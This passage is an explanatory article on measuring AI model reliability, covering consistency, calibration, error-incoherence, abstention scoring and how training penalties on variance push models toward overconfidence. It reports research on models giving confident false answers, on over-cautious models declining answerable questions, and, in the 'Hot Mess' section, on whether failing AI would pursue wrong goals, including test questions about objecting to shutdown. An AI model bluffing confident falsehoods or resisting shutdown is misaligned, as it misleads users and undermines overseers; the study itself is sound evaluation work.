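The consistency score doesn't change when an agent admits doubt, but another of their measures, predictability, does. After each task, they ask the agent how confident it is that it succeeded, and they calculate predictability as 1 minus the Brier score. On tasks with a 70% success rate, an agent that reports 70% gets 0.79 and one that reports 100% gets 0.70. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Robustness measures how well performance holds up under changes such as a reworded request. Consistency also covers the agent's sequence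 of actions and its costs.

An agent that always fails, and says so, gets perfect scores for both outcome consistency and predictability. These scores are therefore meaningful only alongside accuracy. If a developer trained an agent on outcome consistency alone, improving from 0% to 50% success on a hard task would lower the agent's score from 1 to 0.

### What fifteen models did

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench five times each. Over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

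Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but outcome consistency stayed low. On GAIA, recent models were no better than earlier ones at giving higher confidence to tasks they completed than to tasks they failed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between runs. Most models performed well despite simulated technical faults, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

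Some of the apparent overconfidence came from the benchmark. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks improved measured calibration for almost every agent but didn't reliably improve consistency.

Their consistency figures are also somewhat inflated. With only five runs, chance makes the observed success rate more extreme on average than the true one, which raises the score. A task with a true success rate of 70% would get an average consistency score of 0.33 instead of 0.16. The researchers also set the temperature to zero wherever they could, and warn that agents may be less consistent at the settings that give the best accuracy.

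At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so runs differ only because of small numerical differences, for example when a server handles a different number of requests at once. These can change a choice only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but the agent's later steps may then diverge. Such variation shows that a choice was close, but not how likely each answer is to be right. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's doubt should ask for a probability or sample at a higher temperature.

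### How much of the error is inconsistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask a related question about safety. If a very capable AI fails, will it consistently pursue the wrong goal, or will it behave erratically, like a "hot mess"? They divide a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much individual runs differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes average out completely.

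If each run can only succeed or fail, and the chance of success is p, then the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence equals p. Over many tasks, it is the chance that, after a failed run, another run of the same task would succeed. The table shows how the measures so far differ at the same success rate.

| Chance of success | pass@4 | pass^4 | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence |
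|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 76% | 1% | 0.16 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 99% | 24% | 0.16 | 0.7 |
| 0.97 | almost 100% | 89% | 0.88 | 0.97 |

A model with a 97% success rate is highly consistent by Rabanser and colleagues' measure, but its errors are almost entirely incoherent because nearly all of them would disappear on a second try. High error-incoherence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is unreliable.

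Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would object to being switched off. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

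Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions also take longer, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, and usually reduced incoherence.

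In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

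### The answer format changes the result

A model's error-incoherence depends on whether its output can express uncertainty. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.7. The Brier version of the measure calculates the error by adding the squared errors for both answers.

If the model outputs "70% and 30%" in every run, its error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Its answers never vary, so the variance and error-incoherence are both 0. If it instead gives one answer per run, sampled from the same probabilities, it is wrong 30% of the time with an error of 2 each time, so its average error is 0.60. The bias is still 0.18, which leaves a variance of 0.42 and an error-incoherence of 0.42/0.60 = 0.7. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, but most of its error looks erratic in the second because of the answer format alone.

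If a model's samples reflect its uncertainty accurately, its error-incoherence should be 0.5. Suppose A is correct on 70% of similar questions and B on 30%, and the model samples each answer at that rate. The average error of the sampled answers is then 0.84, which is twice their variance. The same ratio holds for any number of options and any calibrated probabilities. This is the spread-error test for a single forecast drawn from an ensemble. A value below 0.5 suggests that the samples vary too little for the number of errors, and a value above 0.5 suggests that they vary too much. A developer who tried to push error-incoherence down to zero would be training models to give the same wrong answers every time.

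Hägele and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Their main results for the science and general knowledge questions come from asking the leading models to give a probability for each option. A model could therefore report the same doubt every time and get an error-incoherence of zero. The variance in these results is report noise, because the questions and options stayed the same. The researchers say that asking for single answers gave qualitatively similar results, so the answer format alone cannot explain why incoherence rises with reasoning length. The format may still affect the results for Qwen3, which gave single answers.

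### Criticism and replies

Critics objected that the measure ignores how much a model gets wrong. An almost perfect model could have high error-incoherence because its bias is smaller than its variance, while a broken model that gives every question the same answer scores zero. The researchers agreed about the broken model, but said they deliberately chose a ratio to study what kinds of error remain as the total falls. They also argued that inconsistent misbehaviour would be less dangerous than the same amount of consistent misbehaviour, because separate runs would be less likely to pursue the same unwanted goal.

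Another complaint was that the paper emphasised the results in which larger models were less coherent, although coherence stayed the same or improved in most comparisons. One of the researchers replied that the overall conclusion depends on how much weight each experiment gets. In their blog summary, Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent". They also conceded that "coherence" has other meanings, such as making few errors, and now specify that by incoherence they mean the share of error due to variance.

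The finding about longer reasoning has a different weakness. Some questions may have only one answer that can be supported by a short argument, but several that can be supported by a long one. Long answers to those questions would then vary more because of the questions, even if longer reasoning did not make a model more erratic. Comparing long and short answers to the same question does not rule this out.

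Critics also pointed out that varying behaviour can be the best strategy. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and a novelist wants a writing assistant to offer different ideas. Variance is a fault only if the user would have been better off without it, and error-incoherence alone cannot show this.

The most disputed claim was that future AI accidents may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. The critics thought results from these models did not justify conclusions about far more capable ones. The researchers replied that trends measured in small models have often continued in larger ones, and that they trust such trends more than thought experiments. But the experiments used tasks with known right answers and no serious flaw in the training goal, so they provide little evidence about a model trained towards a bad goal, as the researchers acknowledge.

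### What report noise costs

A noisy probability always costs the forecaster something. Suppose an event has probability p given the evidence, and a model's report q varies between runs for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Its expected Brier score is

(mean of q − p)² + Var(q) + p(1 − p).

The first term is systematic error, the second, Var(q), is report noise, and the third is the unavoidable uncertainty about the event. Nothing in the formula offsets Var(q), so for a given average report, less noise is always better.

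If a model gives 80% to one event and 20% to another, that difference can improve its score by increasing resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. A change from 80% to 60% between runs, for the same event and on the same evidence, cannot help separate them. An evaluator should therefore calculate the variance within each question before treating any of it as noise, because the variance of all the forecasts together also includes differences between questions that may reflect knowledge.

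For the ten varying reports from the first section, this noise worsens the Brier score by 0.015 and raises the expected log loss from 0.611 to 0.653. Averaging ten independent reports would cut the Brier penalty to 0.0015 but leave any systematic error unchanged.

Hägele and colleagues saw this pattern when they collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging is harder for an agent that takes actions, because it can't average actions such as sending an email.

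Noise in a model's reported probabilities often has little effect on its average score. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, a forecasting system's probabilities moved by 0.06 on average between runs. If that noise were normally distributed, it would add only 0.003 to the Brier score, yet 12% of the system's forecasts flipped. For someone who acts on a single forecast, the number of changed decisions is a more useful measure of noise than the average score.

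A proper score already penalizes noise in a model's reports by the right amount. An evaluator who wants to know why a score is bad can measure and list the noise separately, without adding another penalty.

### Separating noise from missing information

Rerunning an AI model reveals only the noise that changes between runs. The bias-information-noise model of Satopää and colleagues also covers irrelevant details that affect a forecast the same way in every run, such as the mention of a famous company.

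In their model, an event happens if the hidden total of many influences exceeds a threshold. Information is the part of this total that a forecaster can detect, noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the total, and bias shifts all the forecaster's probabilities up or down.

To see how these differ, suppose the hidden total is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the event happens if the total is positive. Three unbiased forecasters each see part of the total. The first sees a part that accounts for half its variance, and the second sees a part that accounts for a quarter. The third sees a part that accounts for half, but with unrelated noise of variance 0.25 added, and treats what they see as accurate.

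| Forecaster | Variance of forecasts | Covariance of forecasts with outcomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the information | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| A quarter of the information | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.210 |
| Half the information, plus noise | 0.102 | 0.074 | 0.205 |

The noise does almost as much harm as losing half the information, but it makes forecasts more extreme, while losing information keeps them closer to 50%. A score that penalised only spread would therefore favour the less informed forecaster over both of the others, including the best.

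The covariance column helps to tell them apart, because it measures how closely the forecasts follow what happens. For the two calibrated forecasters, it equals the variance of their forecasts. The noisy forecaster's variance exceeds its covariance by 0.028, and that part of the spread does not help to predict anything. Deliberate exaggeration would create a similar gap, but repeating the questions can help to distinguish it from report noise, because exaggeration would be much the same in every run.

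A developer can reduce report noise by averaging or training, but a model that lacks information needs better sources or more knowledge. Until it has them, the honest response is to report probabilities closer to 50%.

### When the answer ought to change

So far the evidence has stayed the same from run to run, but in public use it often changes. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and described the exercise in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. Its staff checked by hand the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They assessed accuracy, use of sources, whether the information was current, fairness on civic questions, and consistency, which meant giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

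Many answers were accurate, and none of the chatbots repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped answering coherently. Chatbots also presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied across the whole country.

A changed answer can also be an improvement. In an earlier trial, Full Fact found that some chatbots corrected false statements after a few days, often citing the charity's own fact checks, while others kept repeating their mistakes. If we counted every change as a failure, the chatbots that corrected their mistakes would look worse than those that didn't.

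Asking a model the same question once a day is not enough to explain why its answer changed. The model may have sampled a different answer, found different web pages or received an update from its developer, or the facts may have changed. Even if only the sampling differs, a model that gives each of two conflicting answers half the time will contradict its previous day's answer 50% of the time.

Suppose an evaluator instead asks the question five times each day, and gets the same wrong answer every time on Sunday and the right one every time on Monday. If the probabilities of the answers hadn't changed, there would be at most a 1 in 512 chance of such a reversal, so the evaluator can look for a new source or a new version of the model. If the evaluator saved the web pages that the chatbot read on Sunday, they can repeat the question on Monday with the same evidence.

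### Three questions for an evaluator

**Does the evidence settle the answer?** The evaluator should give the model the same evidence each time and ask whether a careful person could reach a single answer from it. If so, as with the coffee mugs, a calculation or a clear refund policy, variation in the answer is a fault, and pass^k is a suitable measure. Variation in wording doesn't matter if the meaning stays the same. If the answer depends on a fact the model may not know, or on an event that hasn't happened yet, the evaluator should check how the variation relates to error.

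An evaluator can test whether variation between runs predicts error by collecting the questions on which about 70% of runs agree and checking how often the most common answer is right. If it is right about 70% of the time, the samples are a fair guide to the model's uncertainty. If it is right 98% of the time, the model usually finds the right answer, and the variation is mostly noise that a majority vote would remove. If it is right only 45% of the time, the model's answers vary too little given how often it is wrong, and making them more consistent would hide the problem.

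Evaluators should judge the most common answer rather than each run separately. Runs that disagree cannot all be right, so a question with split answers will have lower average accuracy even if the split is pure noise.

**Did the model state its doubt?** Even when the spread of a model's answers across runs is well calibrated, it doesn't help someone who asks once and gets an answer with no stated doubt. The model should give its best answer every time, with the same probability beside it. The evaluator can ask for that probability and grade it with a proper scoring rule, which rewards an honest 70% and penalizes the model if the figure varies between runs. If the model must give a single answer without a probability, it can express doubt only by declining to answer.

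## Grading answers when a model may decline to answer

Researchers call it abstention when a model declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Whether abstaining is a good choice depends on how the test scores a wrong answer compared with no answer.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Answering is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if the model is guessing someone's birthday at random. Some answer always has a chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best response, as Kalai and colleagues prove for any set of beliefs in their April 2026 *Nature* paper.

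They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

### Setting a price for errors

An evaluator can discourage guessing by deducting L points for each wrong answer, while an abstention still scores zero. The expected score from answering is then

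p − L(1 − p),

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows this threshold for several penalties, with the expected score from answering at three levels of confidence.

| Penalty L | Answer if p exceeds | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

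Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, just as it should with a 3-point penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues prefer partial credit because the credit equals the confidence threshold.

The rule is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow studied pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. The best policy is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold that depends on how heavily errors and rejections are penalized.

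Exams for people have also penalized wrong answers. *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts*, from the United Nations University, gives the example of older versions of the SAT, the US college entrance exam. Until 2016, the SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. Answering therefore raised a student's expected score only if the chance of being right was above 20%, the success rate of a blind guess. A student who could rule out even one option did better to guess than to leave the question blank. A penalty that small would do little to stop a language model from presenting as fact an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

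A single penalty tests a model's confidence at only one threshold. With L = 1, a model should answer whether it is 51% or 99% sure, and the score treats both answers alike. An evaluator can learn more by repeating the questions with different penalties. Suppose the credit for abstaining, t, takes every value between 0 and 1, and a model with confidence q answers whenever t is below q. Its average score is

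(1 + x − (x − q)²)/2,

where x is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last term inside the brackets is the Brier score, so the model does best by acting on its true confidence. A few well-spaced penalties approximate this average, even though the model never states a probability.

### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some false answers unavoidable, even if the training text contains no errors. Their proof relies on the fact that any language model can be used to classify statements as true or false, by accepting those to which it assigns more than a certain probability. If the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, its rate of false statements when writing must be at least about twice its misclassification rate. The model will misclassify many statements when there is no pattern to learn, as with the birthdays of strangers.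 In a simplified version of the problem, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats those facts many times. Kalai and colleagues do not consider false answers inevitable in a finished model, since later training can teach it to abstain.

Developers have little reason to teach models to admit uncertainty if doing so lowers the scores they publish. In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from four popular leaderboards and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". These nine included multiple-choice science exams, competition mathematics and SWE-bench, which gives a model zero whether it submits a faulty software repair or admits that it could not find a working one.

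The exception was WildBench, in which an AI grader scores replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might score only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with factual errors can score 5 or 6 under the grading instructions.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions and one of the ten benchmarks, also reports calibration error. Kalai and colleagues argue that this does not measure hallucination, their term for confident, plausible falsehoods. A model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero. Its confidence reports are honest, and a careful reader would ignore its answers, but a reader who overlooks the stated confidence would believe something false.

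### Telling the model the rules

When a benchmark doesn't disclose its penalty for wrong answers, the model has to guess how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state in the question how errors and abstentions are scored. A rubric can also state that there is no penalty, and the model should then always give its best guess. With this instruction, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%, which shows that its lower accuracy in the ordinary test had come from caution rather than from a lack of knowledge.

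The researchers' main experiment, from February 2026, tested whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt the method described in the first section, a simpler relative of semantic entropy. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and declines if its two answers are inconsistent. When the rubric set no penalty for wrong answers, abstaining had no benefit, so the model instead chose the better of its two answers.

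Each cell shows the average score without the method, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rules not stated | L = 1, rules not stated | Accuracy, rules stated | L = 1, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
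| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the rules unstated, the method lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it also cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 (the first column minus the second). With the rules stated, the method improved all eight scores.

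Stating the rules helped even without the method. Grok 4's score at L = 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the penalty was stated. Kalai and colleagues found that in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

The table supports open rubrics less strongly than it supports penalties. The method already scores higher in the second column, where the model doesn't know about the penalty, so deducting points is enough to give abstaining an advantage. Under an open rubric, the method's small gains in accuracy come from choosing between two answers rather than from abstaining, so they show that a developer can adapt the method to a stated rule, but not that abstaining improves accuracy.

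At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than never answering. A negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9. A model with accurate confidence that followed the instructions would score at least zero on average, because it could always decline. The researchers conclude that the models were strongly overconfident. However, a model with accurate confidence would also score badly if it ignored the stated threshold. Asking for a probability as well would help to distinguish overconfidence from failure to follow the threshold.

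### Objections to answer-or-abstain tests

Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Someone who asks about a lift's weight limit doesn't add that a mistake will lose nine points, and a model that is careful only when it sees a rubric could still bluff in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rubric are closer to real conversations. Such tests could penalise an error about the weight limit more than one about the meaning of an acronym, to measure whether the model recognises the stakes. Evaluators would then have to agree on how serious each error is. A developer could avoid part of the problem by stating a confidence threshold in a product's standing instructions. A test with a stated rubric would then be realistic for that product.

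No single threshold suits every use. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model gains on average by answering even when it is only 51% sure, which may suit a pub quiz but not a question about a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues consider this penalty better than none, and recommend testing each model at several thresholds.

The objection that answer-or-abstain tests leave out hedges such as "probably" is harder to meet. A model that is 70% sure scores best by withholding a potentially useful answer if the penalty for errors is 3, and by answering without a warning if the penalty is 1. Kalai and colleagues say they kept the three categories simple on purpose, and would like future tests to cover phrases such as "I would guess". Such phrases mean different things to different readers, and some AI judges mark down hedged wording. Where the format allows it, asking for a probability and grading it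 with a proper scoring rule keeps information about the model's confidence that is lost when it can only answer or abstain.

### A score based on the whole distribution

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, tries to credit partial doubt in multiple-choice tests. The evaluator adds "I don't know" to the options and reads the probability that the model assigns to each. If c is the probability of the right answer, w is the total for the wrong answers and k is the probability of "I don't know", the Distributional Correctness Score is

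(c − w)(1 − k).

The score runs from −1 for certainty in a wrong answer to 1 for certainty in the right one, and complete abstention scores zero. Burns also lets evaluators weight c and w differently.

Suppose two models both assign 40% probability to the right answer. One puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The other puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know", and scores 0.12. Both would get a full point for accuracy, because each gives the right answer more probability than any other single option.

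Burns says that the score is intentionally not a proper scoring rule, because benchmark questions have fixed answers and asking how often each option is correct would be meaningless. But a probability can describe what a model knows about a fixed fact. Even on questions with fixed answers, such as Kalai's birthday, a model can be right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence.

For example, a model might believe that answer A is 70% likely to be right and answer B is 30% likely.

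| A | B | "I don't know" | Score if A is right | Score if B is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claiming certainty scores two and a half times as much as reporting the belief honestly. In general, if the most likely answer has probability p, the best expected score for a given k is (2p − 1)(1 − k)². The model does best by putting everything on the most likely answer when p is above one half, and everything on "I don't know" when p is below it. Burns's weights move this threshold to L/(1 + L), where L is the weight on wrong answers divided by the weight on right ones. A model trained on this score would learn the same all-or-nothing choice as one trained with a simple penalty, and would hide the partial doubt that the score was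 meant to credit.

A model that reports its uncertainty honestly can also score low, so a low score doesn't show that a model is overconfident. Burns tested six small open-weight models on twelve benchmarks. All six scored below zero on the same six benchmarks, which Burns interprets as a significant tendency to hallucinate. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 68%. But a perfectly calibrated model that gave 68% to its top answer on every four-option question, and divided the rest evenly, would score about −0.01.

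### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a large benchmark with an error penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models could not search for answers. Their instructions were to answer only if they were confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong. The rubric was therefore partly open, since the models were given the ranking of outcomes but not the size of the penalty.

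An AI grader classifies each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score is

100 × (correct − incorrect)/(all questions),

so L is 1 and the threshold is 50%. A partially correct answer, such as "25" when the question asks for 24.8, counts as zero, like an abstention.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Haiku still scored higher, at about −6 to GPT-5's −10, because it gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, compared with about 49% for GPT-5.

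Scores have since risen sharply, although a revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaders on 1 November 2026 were Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

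The order of these two models depends on the penalty. The table applies other penalties to the same answers.

| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. It might decline more questions if it were told that the penalty was 9, which is a reason to rerun the test that way.

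The company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, uses the benchmark differently. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. A new right answer shrinks the denominator, so it can raise the rate.

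Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and declines 10. The two components together add 8.36 points to its index. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, its hallucination rate rises from 22/32 to 22/31, and the total falls slightly, to 8.35. This model would gain nothing by answering a declined question even if it were certain of the answer. For a model with 59 right, 5 wrong and 36 declined, answering one more question raises the expected total only if the model is more than about 59% confident. The net score avoids this problem because its confidence threshold is 50% regardless of how the model did on the other questions.

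### When a model declines too often

Too much caution also lowers a model's score. A model that declines a question loses the p − L(1 − p) points it could have expected from answering. With L = 1, declining when 80% sure lowers the expected score by 0.6 points, as much as answering when 20% sure.

Measures that count only errors don't capture what is lost when a model declines to answer. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1%. A program that always printed "I don't know" would get 0%. The net score is harder to exploit, but it still favored silence when few models could score above zero. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that never answered would have ranked fourth out of the original 36. Even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions. By November 2026, a silent model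 would have been 54 points behind the leader.

Excessive abstention can also look like ignorance. In Burns's tests, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of exactly 0% on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical problems, although random guessing would get half of them right. Its Distributional Correctness Score was slightly positive, so on at least some questions it must have assigned more probability to the right answer than to the wrong one, and more to "I don't know" than to either. Burns attributes the result to a failure to understand the modified format.

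A high abstention rate can still be appropriate. An evaluator can check by asking the model for its best guess on the questions it declined. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions. When told to guess, it gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, and only about 6 of those were right, so declining them was sensible for any penalty L above about 0.1. Only 43% of the answers it originally gave were right, so at L = 1 it was still answering too often.

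Averaging the accuracy a model would have had over all the questions it declined can hide mistakes. Suppose it would have answered half of them with 80% accuracy and the other half with 10% accuracy. The average is 45%, which is below the threshold for L = 1, but the model should have answered the first half. The evaluator should therefore group the declined questions by the model's stated confidence and check whether its accuracy in any group would have passed the threshold.

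How often a model should abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. When no rubric was stated, Kalai and colleagues' method led Gemini 3 Pro to give about 10 fewer right answers and about 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. If each wrong answer loses one point (L = 1), that raises the score by about 9 points. At the SAT's penalty of a quarter of a point, the model would lose about 10 points from right answers and avoid fewer than 5 points in penalties.

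Declining to answer is more useful when the system can then look for the answer elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which know less but decline more readily, may suit systems that can pass a question to a search tool. If a search earns v points on average after subtracting its cost, the model should answer from memory only when its probability of being correct, p, exceeds (v + L)/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With L = 1 and v = 0.6, the threshold is 80%, compared with 50% without search.

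Evaluators should publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers at each penalty for wrong answers they tested, instead of a single score. A hospital and a quiz app could then each apply their own penalty to the same results.

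## Working out when a penalty on variance trains overconfidence

A developer who wants more consistent answers may subtract points for variance during training, or reward a model when its answers agree with each other. Whether this produces overconfidence depends on which variance the score penalizes. The table shows the best strategy under four scoring schemes for a model that gives answer A a 70% chance of being right.

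| What the score discourages | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Spread of the stated probability, with weight 0.5 | State 90% |
| Variance of the Brier reward, with weight 1 | State 61% |
| Wrong answers among its samples | Answer A every time |
| Report noise | State 70% every time |

A penalty on report noise is harmless, because a model can avoid it by stating its honest probability in every run, and the Brier score already penalizes such noise. Each of the other schemes changes what the model reports.

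### Penalising the spread of a stated probability

A stated probability q implies a spread of q(1 − q), which is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with that probability. It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If a developer mistakes this spread for unreliability and subtracts k times it from a Brier reward, the expected reward is

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p) − kq(1 − q),

where p is the model's belief. For k below 1, the slope of this expression is zero at

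q = (p − k/2)/(1 − k),

and the best report is 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. Subtracting one half from both sides gives a simpler form, q − ½ = (p − ½)/(1 − k). The penalty therefore stretches every belief away from 50% by the same factor.

| Weight k | Report for a 60% belief | Report for a 70% belief | Report for a 90% belief | Beliefs reported as 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
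| 0 | 60% | 70% | 90% | Only 100% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 72% | 94% | 95% or more |
| 0.25 | 63% | 77% | 100% | 87.5% or more |
| 0.5 | 70% | 90% | 100% | 75% or more |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Anything above 50% |

At k = 0.5, a 70% belief becomes a 90% report. Its expected Brier loss is then 0.25, the same as for a report of 50%, so the exaggeration cancels all the benefit of the model's knowledge. A reader who knew k could recover the 70% belief from the 90% report. But beliefs of 75% and 99% both become 100%, and nobody can tell them apart from the report.

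With k = 1, the penalised loss is (1 − q)² + q(1 − q) = 1 − q if the event happens, and q if it does not. This is absolute error, which rewards claims of certainty. The Brier score equals absolute error minus a credit of q(1 − q) for spread, much like the credit in the CRPS, and the penalty removes a fraction k of that credit.

The log score limits the overconfidence but does not prevent it. Suppose the developer subtracts half the entropy of the stated probability, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), from a log score. A model with a 70% belief then maximizes its expected score by reporting about 81%. It should still report 100% only if it is certain, because a single mistake would bring an infinite loss.

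Forecasts of a number suffer in the same way. Suppose a model forecasts a normal distribution with the right mean and a stated variance of v, when the true variance is 1. Apart from a constant, its expected log score is

−½ ln v − 1/(2v),

which is highest at v = 1. If the developer subtracts half the stated variance, the best v satisfies v² + v − 1 = 0, so it is 0.618. The model's 90% interval then extends 1.29 units on either side of the mean instead of 1.64, and contains the outcome only about 80% of the time.

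The distortion grows with the uncertainty. With a true variance of 4, the best stated variance is 1.56, and the 90% interval covers about 70% of outcomes. The distortion also depends on the units. Switching from metres to centimetres would multiply every variance by 10,000 and make the same penalty far harsher.

### Penalising the variance of the reward

A developer might instead want to avoid occasional large losses, and so penalise the variance of the reward itself. Under the Brier score, the losses for the two outcomes differ by 1 − 2q, so the variance of the reward is p(1 − p)(1 − 2q)². If the developer subtracts λ times this variance, the best report satisfies

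q − ½ = (p − ½)/(1 + 4λp(1 − p)).

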